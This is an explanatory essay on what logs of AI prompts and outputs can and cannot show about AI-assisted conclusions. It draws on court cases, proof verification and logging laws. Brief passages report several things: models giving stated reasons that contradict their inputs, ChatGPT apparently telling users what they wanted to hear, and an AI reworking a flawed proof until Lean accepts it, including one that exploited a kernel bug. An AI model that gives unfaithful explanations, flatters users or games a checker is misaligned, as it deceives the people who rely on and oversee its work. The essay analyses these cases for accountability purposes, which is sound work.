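# Can a record of prompts and outputs show why an AI-assisted conclusion was reached?

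## What a record contains and what can be asked of it

A record of AI use is whatever a person or organisation keeps about how they used an AI system on a piece of work. Researchers, auditors, lawyers and civil servants now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to search, sort, summarise and draft, but they are still responsible for the conclusions. Universities and publishers increasingly tell them to keep a record as they work. Frontiers, a publisher of scientific journals, advises researchers in *Stay traceable* to log their prompts, model names and versions, and dates of use. Under the University of Rochester's *Guidelines for Transparency of GenAI Use in Research* (2026), researchers who rely heavily on AI should also keep the documents they supplied with the prompts, the outputs, and an account of how the outputs were changed before being used in the work.

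Most of this advice includes the same four items, which make up the basic record: the tool, its version, the prompts (what the user typed) and the outputs (what came back). The person most likely to need this record is a challenger, meaning anyone who tests the work without having made it, such as an auditor, an opposing party in a lawsuit, a journal reviewer or a sceptical colleague. How much a challenger can learn from the basic record depends on how the tool produces its outputs.

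### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. The loop runs until the model produces a special end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. In the notation of Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on natural language processing, each step draws

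$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the input text, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $\theta$ stands for the numbers the model learned in training. Students who work through USC's *What Could the Model Have Said?* (2026) can watch a single step. They type "The most important thing about education is" into a small model and see its ten likeliest next words, ranked by probability. A saved output is one path through hundreds of such choices, and it holds no trace of the others.

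The text the model receives for one answer is its context, which is usually more than what the user typed. It can include earlier turns of the conversation, documents the software retrieved, results from other tools, and a system prompt. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider or the deploying organisation places before the user's prompt, and the user often cannot see it.

Two settings, temperature and seed, control how the software picks each token. Temperature changes the probabilities. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p$ gets a new probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. Suppose a model is about to label a document and gives "Not" a probability of 0.7 and "Relevant" 0.3. At temperature 1 these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 they become about 0.84 and 0.16, and at 2 about 0.60 and 0.40. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always takes the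 most likely token. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed should give the same picks, but *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) points out that outputs can vary even with a fixed seed or a low temperature.

"Version" can mean a snapshot, which is one fixed, dated release of a model, or a product name, which may refer to different snapshots over time.

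Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before or alongside the answer. An agent is an AI system that works in many steps, using tools such as web search or email and reacting to their results. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the context, runs the tools and parses the outputs. A trajectory is the step-by-step log of the messages, reasoning, tool calls and results in one agent run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers log all of this, as well as rejected plans and "the influence of retrieved information on decisions". The harness can log that the agent fetched a page, but the claim that the page influenced the decision is causal and has to be tested.

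### A sample record

In this invented example, a company faces a claim over a leaking pump. An analyst there has to go through 400 emails to find out whether anyone at the company knew about the leak before April. She gives the emails to an AI assistant one at a time and keeps a record. Here is her entry for email 212.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Chat assistant, web version |
| Version | 4.1 |
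| Date | 14 September 2026 |
| Prompt | "Is this email relevant to whether we knew about the pump leak before April? Answer 'Relevant' or 'Not relevant' and give a one-sentence reason." Then the email, dated 9 March: "Can we move Thursday's lunch? The pump people are coming back to look at the seals." |
| Output | "Not relevant. The email is about rescheduling a lunch." |

The assistant labels 31 of the 400 emails relevant. The analyst reports that nobody at the company knew about the leak before April.

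### Five questions for a challenger

A challenger who receives this record may want to know several things, and they call for different evidence.

1. What did the person ask, and what did the system answer?
2. Would the same input give the same answer again?
3. What in the input caused the answer?
4. What did the person do with the answer?
5. Is the conclusion right?

A reader can take only the wording of the question and the answer directly from the entry, and can rely on that wording only if the record is complete and genuine. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a distinction from financial auditing between occurrence (the events in the log really happened) and completeness (every event that happened is in the log). Digital signatures can protect existing entries but can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the analyst asked about email 212 twice, got "Relevant"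 the first time and kept only the second answer, her entry would be misleading even though every word of it was accurate.

Binkyte and colleagues warn that someone could alter interaction logs afterwards to misrepresent how they used the AI. A log can also be unreliable without any tampering. *Stay traceable* supplies ready-made prompts that ask the chatbot itself to write the audit log at the end of a session, including the tool's name and, if known, its version. The chatbot generates this log token by token, just as it generates its other outputs, so a challenger should want the saved conversation as well.

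The entry for email 212 does not show how repeatable the answer is, because it would look the same whether "Not relevant" had a probability of 0.55 or 0.999. At 0.55, nearly half of all fresh attempts would give a different answer. The entry also does not show what caused the answer, which could have been the word "lunch", the shortness of the email, the absence of the word "leak", or something in a system prompt that the analyst never saw.

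Some record forms also cover what the person did. Bristol Training's *LLM Usage Documentation Form* has a box for the human decisions made about the output, and the University of Göttingen's *AI tools for research* calls for an account of how a human checked each result, on the ground that a log without human review "reads like a receipt". These entries go beyond the basic record, but they are the user's own account. If the analyst wrote "checked" for email 212, a challenger would still have to find out whether she opened the email or trusted the label. The limit Zhao describes for approvals is firmer, because a log can show a confirmation under someone's account, but even a complete record cannot show what that person understood or intended.

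Whether the conclusion is right depends on the emails and on what people at the company knew in March, regardless of whether the analyst used an AI system. The conclusion can be true even if the emails were sorted carelessly, and even a careful sort can miss an important email.

### Three senses of "why"

Someone who asks "Why did the assistant label email 212 not relevant?" may want the causes of the output, meaning whatever in the context, the model and the settings produced it. They may want the stated reason, which is that the email is about rescheduling a lunch. Or they may want the grounds, meaning the facts that would justify the label. The grounds here are poor, because people who are "coming back" to look at the seals have been before, which suggests that somebody at the company knew of a problem by 9 March.

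Philosophers draw a similar distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that explain an act, reasons that motivate it and reasons that favour it. In its example, Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivates Othello to kill her, and his belief in it explains the killing. Nothing favours the killing, since she is faithful. Even when a reason favours an act, a different one can motivate it. A finance minister may introduce a sugar tax that would reduce child obesity, but do it because her husband sells low-sugar drinks.

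The parallel with AI outputs is imperfect because a motivating reason, in the philosophers' sense, did guide the person, while a stated reason may not have guided anything. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that when a user asks a model to explain an answer, a further computation produces the explanation, starting from the answer already given, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer. The entry for email 212 has the same weakness even though its label and reason arrived together, because the model produced the label first, and the label was already part of the text when the model produced the reason.

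Stated reasons can also contradict the information the model was given. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had open models choose between candidates using short profiles and say what the rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people have no access to the workings of their own brains either, and that we want an explanation to give reasons, rather than causes, that would make the answer make sense if true. This seems right for judging a single answer. A challenger who knows nothing about the model's internals can compare "the email is about rescheduling a lunch" with the email and see that it leaves out the half that matters. Such reasons are less help with the other 399 emails. A sensible-sounding reason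 for one label doesn't establish whether the assistant tends to miss a passing mention of the pump whenever the main topic is something else, which is a question about causes.

### What the basic record is good for, and where it runs out

One reason to keep the basic record is that it takes a few minutes of copying and pasting, and the alternative is often no record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) observes that when an AI system does harm, organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was live or who approved it. The record can be useful even if it doesn't support an exact rerun. The standard in *Stay traceable* is that someone else should be able to understand what the researcher did, why, and what they verified.

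Prompts and outputs can also reveal serious faults without anyone rerunning the model. In 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a script that used a language model to flag Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. ProPublica obtained the prompts and the code and showed them to experts in AI and procurement. The prompts did not define central terms, such as what counted as a core medical service. The model had put the value of around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth thousands. It had also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, despite filling in every field as "not found". But ProPublica also had the code, in which the script passed on only the first 10,000 characters of each document. A challenger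 with just the prompts and outputs could easily have missed that.

A court case from the same period shows the value and limits of such a record. Judge McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, reviewed the termination of more than 1,400 grants by the National Endowment for the Humanities. The government first produced 27 documents that did not mention AI, and the judge found that they did not permit meaningful review. Later disclosures included a spreadsheet of ChatGPT prompts and answers. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, submitted short grant descriptions with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI. The spreadsheet alone is enough to show that something went wrong when ChatGPT answered "Yes" for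 a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

It is harder to say why ChatGPT gave that answer. McMahon suggested that it might have inferred from the repeated requests that the users wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. That is plausible, but it would require the earlier requests, or some memory of them, to have been in the model's context. A list of prompts and answers does not by itself show that they were. The exact wording of the prompt is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) quoted a version from the spreadsheet with an added instruction not to use the phrase "this description" in the response. The version in the opinion lacks that instruction, and the explanation for the plastics grant begins "This description highlights". Fox may have changed the prompt between batches, or the model may have failed to follow the instruction.

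Most of the evidence about what people did with the answers came from emails and sworn testimony. Fox's colleague Nate Cavanaugh testified that neither of them had looked at the grant applications. The agency's acting chairman, whose name was on the termination letters, testified that he had not known ChatGPT was involved. He had also asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh had refused. McMahon ruled against the government on constitutional grounds and because DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. She did not need to determine why ChatGPT answered as it did.

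## Checking the conclusion before its history

Judge McMahon could decide the grants case without finding out why ChatGPT answered as it did, and many people challenging an AI-assisted conclusion can also do without that explanation. If they can test the conclusion itself, a missing or incomplete record may not matter much. So a challenger should first decide whether they need the history. That depends mostly on the kind of conclusion, and the table lists the kinds roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

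| Conclusion | How to check it directly | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker on it | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Calculation | Redo it from the source figures | Whether the inputs and assumptions were the right ones |
| Quotation | Find the passage in the source | Whether the surrounding text changes its meaning |
| Summary of a surviving source | Compare each claim with the source | Important omissions, unless the challenger reads the whole source |
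| Selection from a million documents | Read the chosen documents and a sample of the rest | A few important documents among the rest |
| Forecast | Wait for the outcome | Whether the forecast was reasonable when people had to act on it |
| Judgement, such as a share of blame | Weigh the reasons and the evidence | Whether a fairer question would have led to a different view |

There are exceptions to this order. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is easier to check than a summary of a 2,000-page inquiry.

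### Three answers about one investment

A New York trust dispute depended partly on a calculation that anyone could have redone. Owen Weber, the beneficiary of a family trust, argued that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold a holiday property in the Bahamas years earlier and invested the money. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by supposing that $250,000 from a sale had gone into the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund at the end of 2004. The fund holds about 60% US stocks and 40% bonds. In *Matter of Weber*, Judge Schopf (2024) noted that Ranson had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot but could not recall his prompts or say what sources Copilot had used.

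Schopf then used a court computer to ask Copilot himself for the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from 31 December 2004 through 31 January 2021, and got $949,070.97. The same question on two more court computers gave $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The highest and lowest answers differ by about $2,800, or 0.3%. Schopf accepted that the variations were "not large" but held that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. He did not work out the correct figure.

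The fund's published returns are enough to do so. In the annual report that Vanguard (2014) filed for the fund, $10,000 invested at the end of 2004 had grown to $19,568 by the end of 2014, so $250,000 would have become $489,200. A later fact sheet from Vanguard (2025) lists the total returns for the next six years as 0.37%, 8.63%, 13.75%, −2.97%, 21.67% and 16.26%. For the last month, January 2021, PortfoliosLab's *Vanguard Balanced Index Fund (VBINX)* has a return of −0.50%. Compounding all of these gives, in dollars,

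$$489{,}200 \times 1.0037 \times 1.0863 \times 1.1375 \times 0.9703 \times 1.2167 \times 1.1626 \times 0.9950 \approx 828{,}600$$

All three of Copilot's answers are about $120,000 too high, an error of 14 to 15%. That error is more than 40 times the gap between the highest and lowest answers. The calculation uses the fund's Investor Shares, which Schopf's decision identifies by ticker symbol. The cheaper Admiral Shares would have reached about $848,800 by the end of 2020, still roughly $100,000 below Copilot's answers.

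The court was therefore right to distrust Copilot here, but the variation among its answers was weak evidence that it was unreliable. Answers can agree closely because they share a mistake. If all three computers had returned $949,070.97, asking three times would not have revealed any error.

Copilot may have counted the whole of 2021 instead of only January. The investment would have been worth about $950,100 by 31 December 2021, and all three answers are within about 0.2% of that. Or Copilot may have applied a constant return of about 8.65% a year, which gives nearly the same result. Schopf's decision gives only the final figures, so a reader can't tell from it whether either explanation is right. A challenger who only wants to know whether $949,070.97 is correct doesn't need to know how Copilot reached it.

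*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, takes a similar view of the case. A calculator or spreadsheet would have been enough for this calculation, and handing over the spreadsheet lets the other side see the assumptions and check the numbers. If an expert skipped that step, Goldman would still want the chatbot queries, but as part of an expert's ordinary duty to show their work, with no special rule for AI. Schopf did make a special rule, holding that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that such evidence should face a hearing on whether the relevant field generally accepts the method.

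Ranson's estimate relied on disputed assumptions, so correct arithmetic would not have been enough to support it. Schopf had rejected the estimate before he turned to Copilot. The trust did not own the property until 2008, so the calculation started more than three years too early. It also left out the $485,000 the property sold for in 2022, and nothing showed that the trustee would have chosen this fund. The start date alone affects the result more than Copilot's error does. Using the annual returns that Total Real Returns lists for 2005 to 2007, moving the investment to the end of 2007 lowers the final value by about $157,000. Schopf could make all these objections without seeing Ranson's prompts.

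### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics is the clearest case where a conclusion can be checked without knowing its history. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Lean's kernel does the checking. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the definitions, whether a professor wrote the proof or an AI agent found it after a thousand failed attempts.

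In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which gives a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean code. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that the work exposed. Nobody needs the agents' logs to verify the proof, because *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, links to the code, and other people can run Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, on it.

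Rerunning a proof checker tests the proof itself, whereas asking Copilot again produces another answer from the same unreliable process. Rerunning the checker may take a large computer, though. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog for mathematicians learning Lean, a mathematician reports that Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic had lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

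People still have to check that the formal statement says what its author meant. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway because it is well-formed. Anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake, since no proof of a false statement should pass. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If it had accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would meet the condition, and a very short proof would pass.

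For Axiom's theorem, the definitions that fix the meaning of the statement take up around 5,600 lines, far fewer than 43.1 million. But Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence that no faulty definition dropped a real group from the list, since the theorem would then be false and the proof should have failed. It is weaker evidence against a definition that accidentally covered too much, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

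A challenger also has to check that the formal statement matches the advertised one. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and by Xena's count the code for around 38 of them does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Even when the theorems match, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the accompanying written proof. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean can change the argument until it passes. The kernel then verifies the formal theorem, but readers who want to rely on the written proof still have to check it.

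The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and it passed Lean's kernel. Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of the bug report. The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of a separate bug there. Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. The model's history might explain how one proof passed both checkers, but the developers could show that the proof was invalid without that history. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which has its own proof of consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Someone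 who doubts a result can run all of them.

### When the result is not enough

These cases support a general view that it does not matter where a conclusion came from. A perfect record of prompts would not make $949,070.97 correct. A challenger with limited time should redo the sum before asking for the chat log.

This works only when the challenger can check the conclusion with reasonable effort, and many conclusions depend on what someone left out. In the pump example, a challenger who finds email 212 can cast doubt on the conclusion without seeing any prompts, but one who hasn't found it must read all 400 emails or find out how the analyst sorted them.

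A challenger usually can't read all of a million documents, and a random sample can miss the few that matter. Suppose an AI system selects 5,000 documents as relevant and rejects the other 995,000. The challenger reads a random sample of 3,000 rejected documents and finds none that are relevant. If a share $p$ of the rejected documents were relevant, the chance of missing all of them in a sample of $n$ would be about $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So the challenger can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the rejected documents are relevant. But 0.1% of 995,000 is nearly 1,000 documents, and a single document can decide a dispute about who knew of a leak.

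A challenger can use the history to decide where to look. Someone who knows that the DOGE script cut off each document after 10,000 characters can go straight to the later pages of the long contracts, which the model never saw. With only the list of flagged contracts, they might need to read a great many contracts before noticing that the model had missed material in those pages.

People have to act on a forecast before they can check it against the outcome. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was reasonable. If a forecaster gives a project a 70% chance of finishing on time and it finishes late, the forecast may still have been reasonable. A long run of similar forecasts would be a better test. Without one, anyone challenging the forecast has to examine how the forecaster arrived at the figure.

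The history matters most for judgements, where there may be no independent answer to check them against. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reported on an expert witness who used ChatGPT to write a report defending the manufacturer 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. The title comes from the ChatGPT prompts. A reader of the finished report could weigh its arguments but could not tell from them that the expert had asked for a particular answer. The prompt gives a court good reason to discount the expert's opinion, even though it does not show that 3M was at fault and some of the arguments may have been sound. Judges and jurors hear experts on questions they cannot easily settle themselves, so they have to rely partly on the expert having asked the question fairly.

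## Obtaining the record

The lawyers who challenged 3M's expert had his prompts. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that they claimed he used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of his report. Most challengers start with less information because someone else holds any record that exists.

No general law in the United States requires people to log their use of AI. A duty to keep evidence usually begins when a person or company reasonably expects a lawsuit. During discovery, the stage before trial when the parties exchange evidence, each side can demand relevant material from the other. The company in the pump example already faces a claim, so its analyst should not clear her chat history. Outside court, an auditor's access depends on a contract or a statute, a journal reviewer's access depends on the journal's policy, and a sceptical colleague can usually only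 ask for the record.

### The prompts behind an expert report

A Connecticut case is the main American test so far of whether an opponent can demand an expert's prompts. In 2021 the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell companies over a petroleum terminal in New Haven, arguing that they had not prepared it for floods and severe storms. CLF's expert witness, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, needed to find the relevant documents among the many that the defendants had handed over.

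Her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used a language model for the first pass. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) gives CLF's account of the work. Kaurov ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in a dedicated Microsoft Azure environment between March and July 2025, and the model returned lists of Bates numbers, the identifiers lawyers stamp on documents. Oreskes, who testified that she had used "AI as a sieve", then reviewed the results herself.

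Her report, served in May 2025, disclosed the use of AI and some of the search terms, as Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) explains. Shell also wanted the prompts and outputs. It argued in a brief, quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay Handing Over AI Prompts, Shell Contends* (2026), that without them it could not tell whether the tools "were supplied with biased or incomplete inputs" or had missed relevant information.

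CLF replied that the model had only narrowed down the documents and had played no part in forming Oreskes's opinions. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, CLF compared the process to technology-assisted review, in which software picks out documents likely to be relevant for people to read. CLF also relied on an agreement with Shell that kept experts' "notes, drafts, or communications" out of discovery. It said that Oreskes had used "search terms" rather than prompts, and that Shell already had the terms.

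Anyone who wants to test the search needs the prompts as well as the search terms. A keyword search for "flooding" returns every document that contains the word, and Shell could repeat it and get the same list. A language model receives the word inside an instruction, and the instruction affects which documents it picks. Suppose one prompt asks for documents that discuss flooding and another asks for documents showing that the company knew flooding was a danger. Both contain the search term, but the second could easily miss a memo in which an engineer doubted the danger. With only the terms, Shell could not tell which kind of search Kaurov had run.

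Thomas Farrish, a magistrate judge who handles disputes before trial, ruled for Shell on 18 May 2026. He held that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery" and that narrowing the documents was part of Oreskes's methodology. He did not think the agreement was clear enough to cover prompts. Judges normally accept a party's good-faith statement that it has nothing more to hand over. But as Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) points out, Kaurov had referred to prompts in a declaration, which gave Shell a reason to doubt CLF. Farrish ordered CLF to disclose any prompts or queries, or to swear after a diligent search that none existed. The law firm Dechert notes that he warned CLF that a false sworn statement could lead to sanctions.

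CLF objected, and District Judge Vernon Oliver put the order on hold in early June. On 20 November he upheld it in full and gave CLF until 18 December to comply. He also added a second ground. Federal rules require an expert's report to state the basis for its opinions, and Oliver held that this basis includes the prompts Oreskes's team used to decide which documents she would review. This goes further than Farrish's ruling, because an expert must supply the basis with the report even if nobody requests it. It also weakens CLF's objection that Shell had never formally served a request.

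These rulings are open to reasonable objections. Mayer Brown considers the precedent for them thin, and CLF pointed out that the one earlier case Farrish cited did not concern expert discovery. In *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* (Clark, 2026), Melissa Weberman, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, says that some people use AI almost like Google, and that lawyers have never thought of Google searches as discoverable. That comparison fits an expert who looks up a date better than one who uses a model to select which of the other side's documents to read and never opens the rest.

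Shell can partly test Oreskes's conclusions without the prompts, because the documents came from the defendants. It can look for documents that contradict her and ask her at trial why she left them out. The prompts would show what Kaurov asked, and might show whether he searched only for evidence supporting one side. The outputs would show what the model answered. To find out whether the same prompt would return the same list, Shell would also need to know exactly which documents the model received. CLF declined to list the Bates numbers of everything it uploaded, though it said Shell already knew which documents Oreskes was working from.

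### When nobody kept the log

The order may produce very little. Kaurov declared that he had not kept a complete log of prompts and outputs, according to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026). CLF had already told Shell in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts. A court cannot order a party to hand over text that no longer exists, but it can make the party search properly and answer under oath.

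Parts of an incomplete log may survive. Kaurov reached GPT-4o through an API, an interface that lets other software call the model, so any scripts he kept may contain the wording of some prompts. Azure's usage records might show when he ran them. The dates matter because prompts sent after Oreskes served her report in May could not have influenced it, and on CLF's account the AI review continued until July, about two months later.

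The consequences of losing a record depend largely on why it was lost. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it. If no other source can replace the information and the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information before telling the jury to assume it was unfavourable to that party.

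Oliver's second ground could subject CLF to a harsher rule. Under Rule 37(c)(1), a party that omits required information from an expert's report generally can't use that information or that witness at trial unless the omission was substantially justified or harmless. Shell asked for sanctions in its original motion, but Farrish's order did not impose any.

Losing the log can also hurt the side that lost it. Arnold & Porter suggests that prompts that show a disciplined approach may make an expert more credible. If Kaurov did ask for every document about flooding, whichever side it helped, CLF may now struggle to prove it. CLF would then be much like the expert in *Matter of Weber*, who could not recall what he had asked Copilot.

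### Prompts an opponent cannot demand

Courts have protected some prompts as work product, meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. This protection is meant to stop one side from reading the other's strategy. The legal researcher Charlotin keeps a database of rulings on prompts, and four from early 2026 show that whether prompts are protected is still unsettled.

In February a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself against the company Gilbarco, reveal how she had used tools such as ChatGPT. The judge reasoned that these are tools rather than people, so using one does not by itself give up legal protection from disclosure. A week later a New York court reached the opposite result in the criminal case of Bradley Heppner, who had used Claude to write reports after becoming the target of a grand jury investigation. The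 court held that Claude was not his lawyer, that no lawyer had directed the work, and that Anthropic's privacy policy left him no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

*Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado on 30 March, falls between the two. The court held that the work-product rule can protect how someone without a lawyer uses AI. But Archie Morgan had to name any AI platform he had used with confidential material from the case, because he had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy. A New Mexico court adopted the same reasoning about work product in *Tym v. Cerno* in April.

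V2X could use the platform's name to check whether the provider was allowed to train on the confidential material. Without the prompts or outputs, the name would not help answer any of the five questions about an AI-assisted conclusion.

According to Arnold & Porter, protection depends less on the technology than on who wrote the prompts, why, and under what terms of service. This accounts for the difference between Morgan and Oreskes. An expert gives evidence, and the other side is entitled to test how she arrived at it, whereas someone preparing their own case is deciding what to argue. This explanation does not fully reconcile Warner's case with Heppner's, where the courts disagreed about how sharing material with a chatbot affects protection. These are all trial-court decisions, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow them.

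In the pump example, work-product protection might cover the analyst's prompts if she sorted the emails for the company's lawyers. It would not cover the emails themselves, because they existed before the dispute. But in discovery each side usually hands over only what it considers relevant. If the company relied on the assistant's labels, its opponent would receive 31 emails, but not email 212. The opponent would then have neither the document that casts doubt on the conclusion nor the prompts that might show how the assistant missed it.

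### Records required before any dispute

Discovery cannot produce evidence that the software has already deleted. Draft One, from the police-equipment company Axon, uses audio from an officer's body camera to draft a report, which the officer then edits and signs. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One did not save the original draft. An Axon product manager had said the company designed it this way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

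Without the draft, a defence lawyer can compare the final report with the recording but can't tell whether a mistake came from the officer or the model. Suppose the report describes a man refusing to show his hands, but the audio contains no such refusal. The officer may have seen it and added it, or the model may have generated it and the officer may have missed the error. The second possibility would be a reason to doubt that the officer read the rest of the report carefully.

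California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI-written draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used AI and any video or audio that the AI used. The report must disclose that AI helped write it, and the officer must sign a statement that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. Draft One didn't save the first draft as it worked in 2025, so a California police department can't lawfully rely on that version unless it saves the draft some other way.

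SB 524 is most useful for finding out what the system answered and what the officer did with it. A lawyer who has the first draft and the final report can see every change the officer made. The recording also helps check whether the report is right, at least for anything the camera picked up. The signature, like any logged approval, is weaker evidence. The minimum audit trail does not include the system prompt or the model's snapshot, so it would do little to help someone rerun the tool or test what caused a particular sentence. The requirement also covers only the first draft, so if an officer generated a second draft and used that instead, it might be missing.

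Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor how the system works in use. For most of these systems the Act does not specify which events to record, and it does not specifically require logging prompts or outputs.

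Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. These entries help establish what the system received and who checked its answer, but they don't show how carefully anyone checked it or how closely anyone else matched.

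Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 sets a similar rule for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both articles cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws can change the period. Six months is short for a lawsuit. If the same minimum had applied to Kaurov's work, CLF could have deleted the March 2025 prompts that September, three months before Shell filed its motion.

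Under Article 21 of the Act, a public authority can request access to a provider's logs, but a rejected job applicant has no equivalent right. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That explanation may be useful, but the applicant would have no log to compare it with.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a company analyst's use of a chatbot to sort emails would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

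### Rules that make a missing record costly

A law can also encourage people to keep records without requiring it. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would have applied to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. If a person giving the same evidence would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, the machine's output would have to meet it too. The party would need to show that the output was based on sufficient facts or data and that reliable methods had been reliably applied to the case. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments.

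Rule 707 would not have changed much for Oreskes, because the standard for experts already covers her. It could have mattered if the pump company had offered the assistant's labels in court through the analyst, as an ordinary witness. The company would then have needed evidence that the assistant could sort such emails reliably, which 400 prompts and answers don't provide. To get that evidence, the company might have had people label a sample of the emails independently and counted the assistant's mistakes. The rule would have helped most in showing whether the conclusion was right, and perhaps whether the assistant would give the same answers again, but it would not have required anyone to explain why the assistant rejected email 212.

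The judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025. Critics argued that the existing standard for experts was enough, and that a separate rule might encourage parties to offer machine outputs without an expert who could answer questions about them. Others thought "machine-generated evidence" was too broad and the exemption too vague. In June 2026 the proposal went back for further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider work on AI rules, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI.

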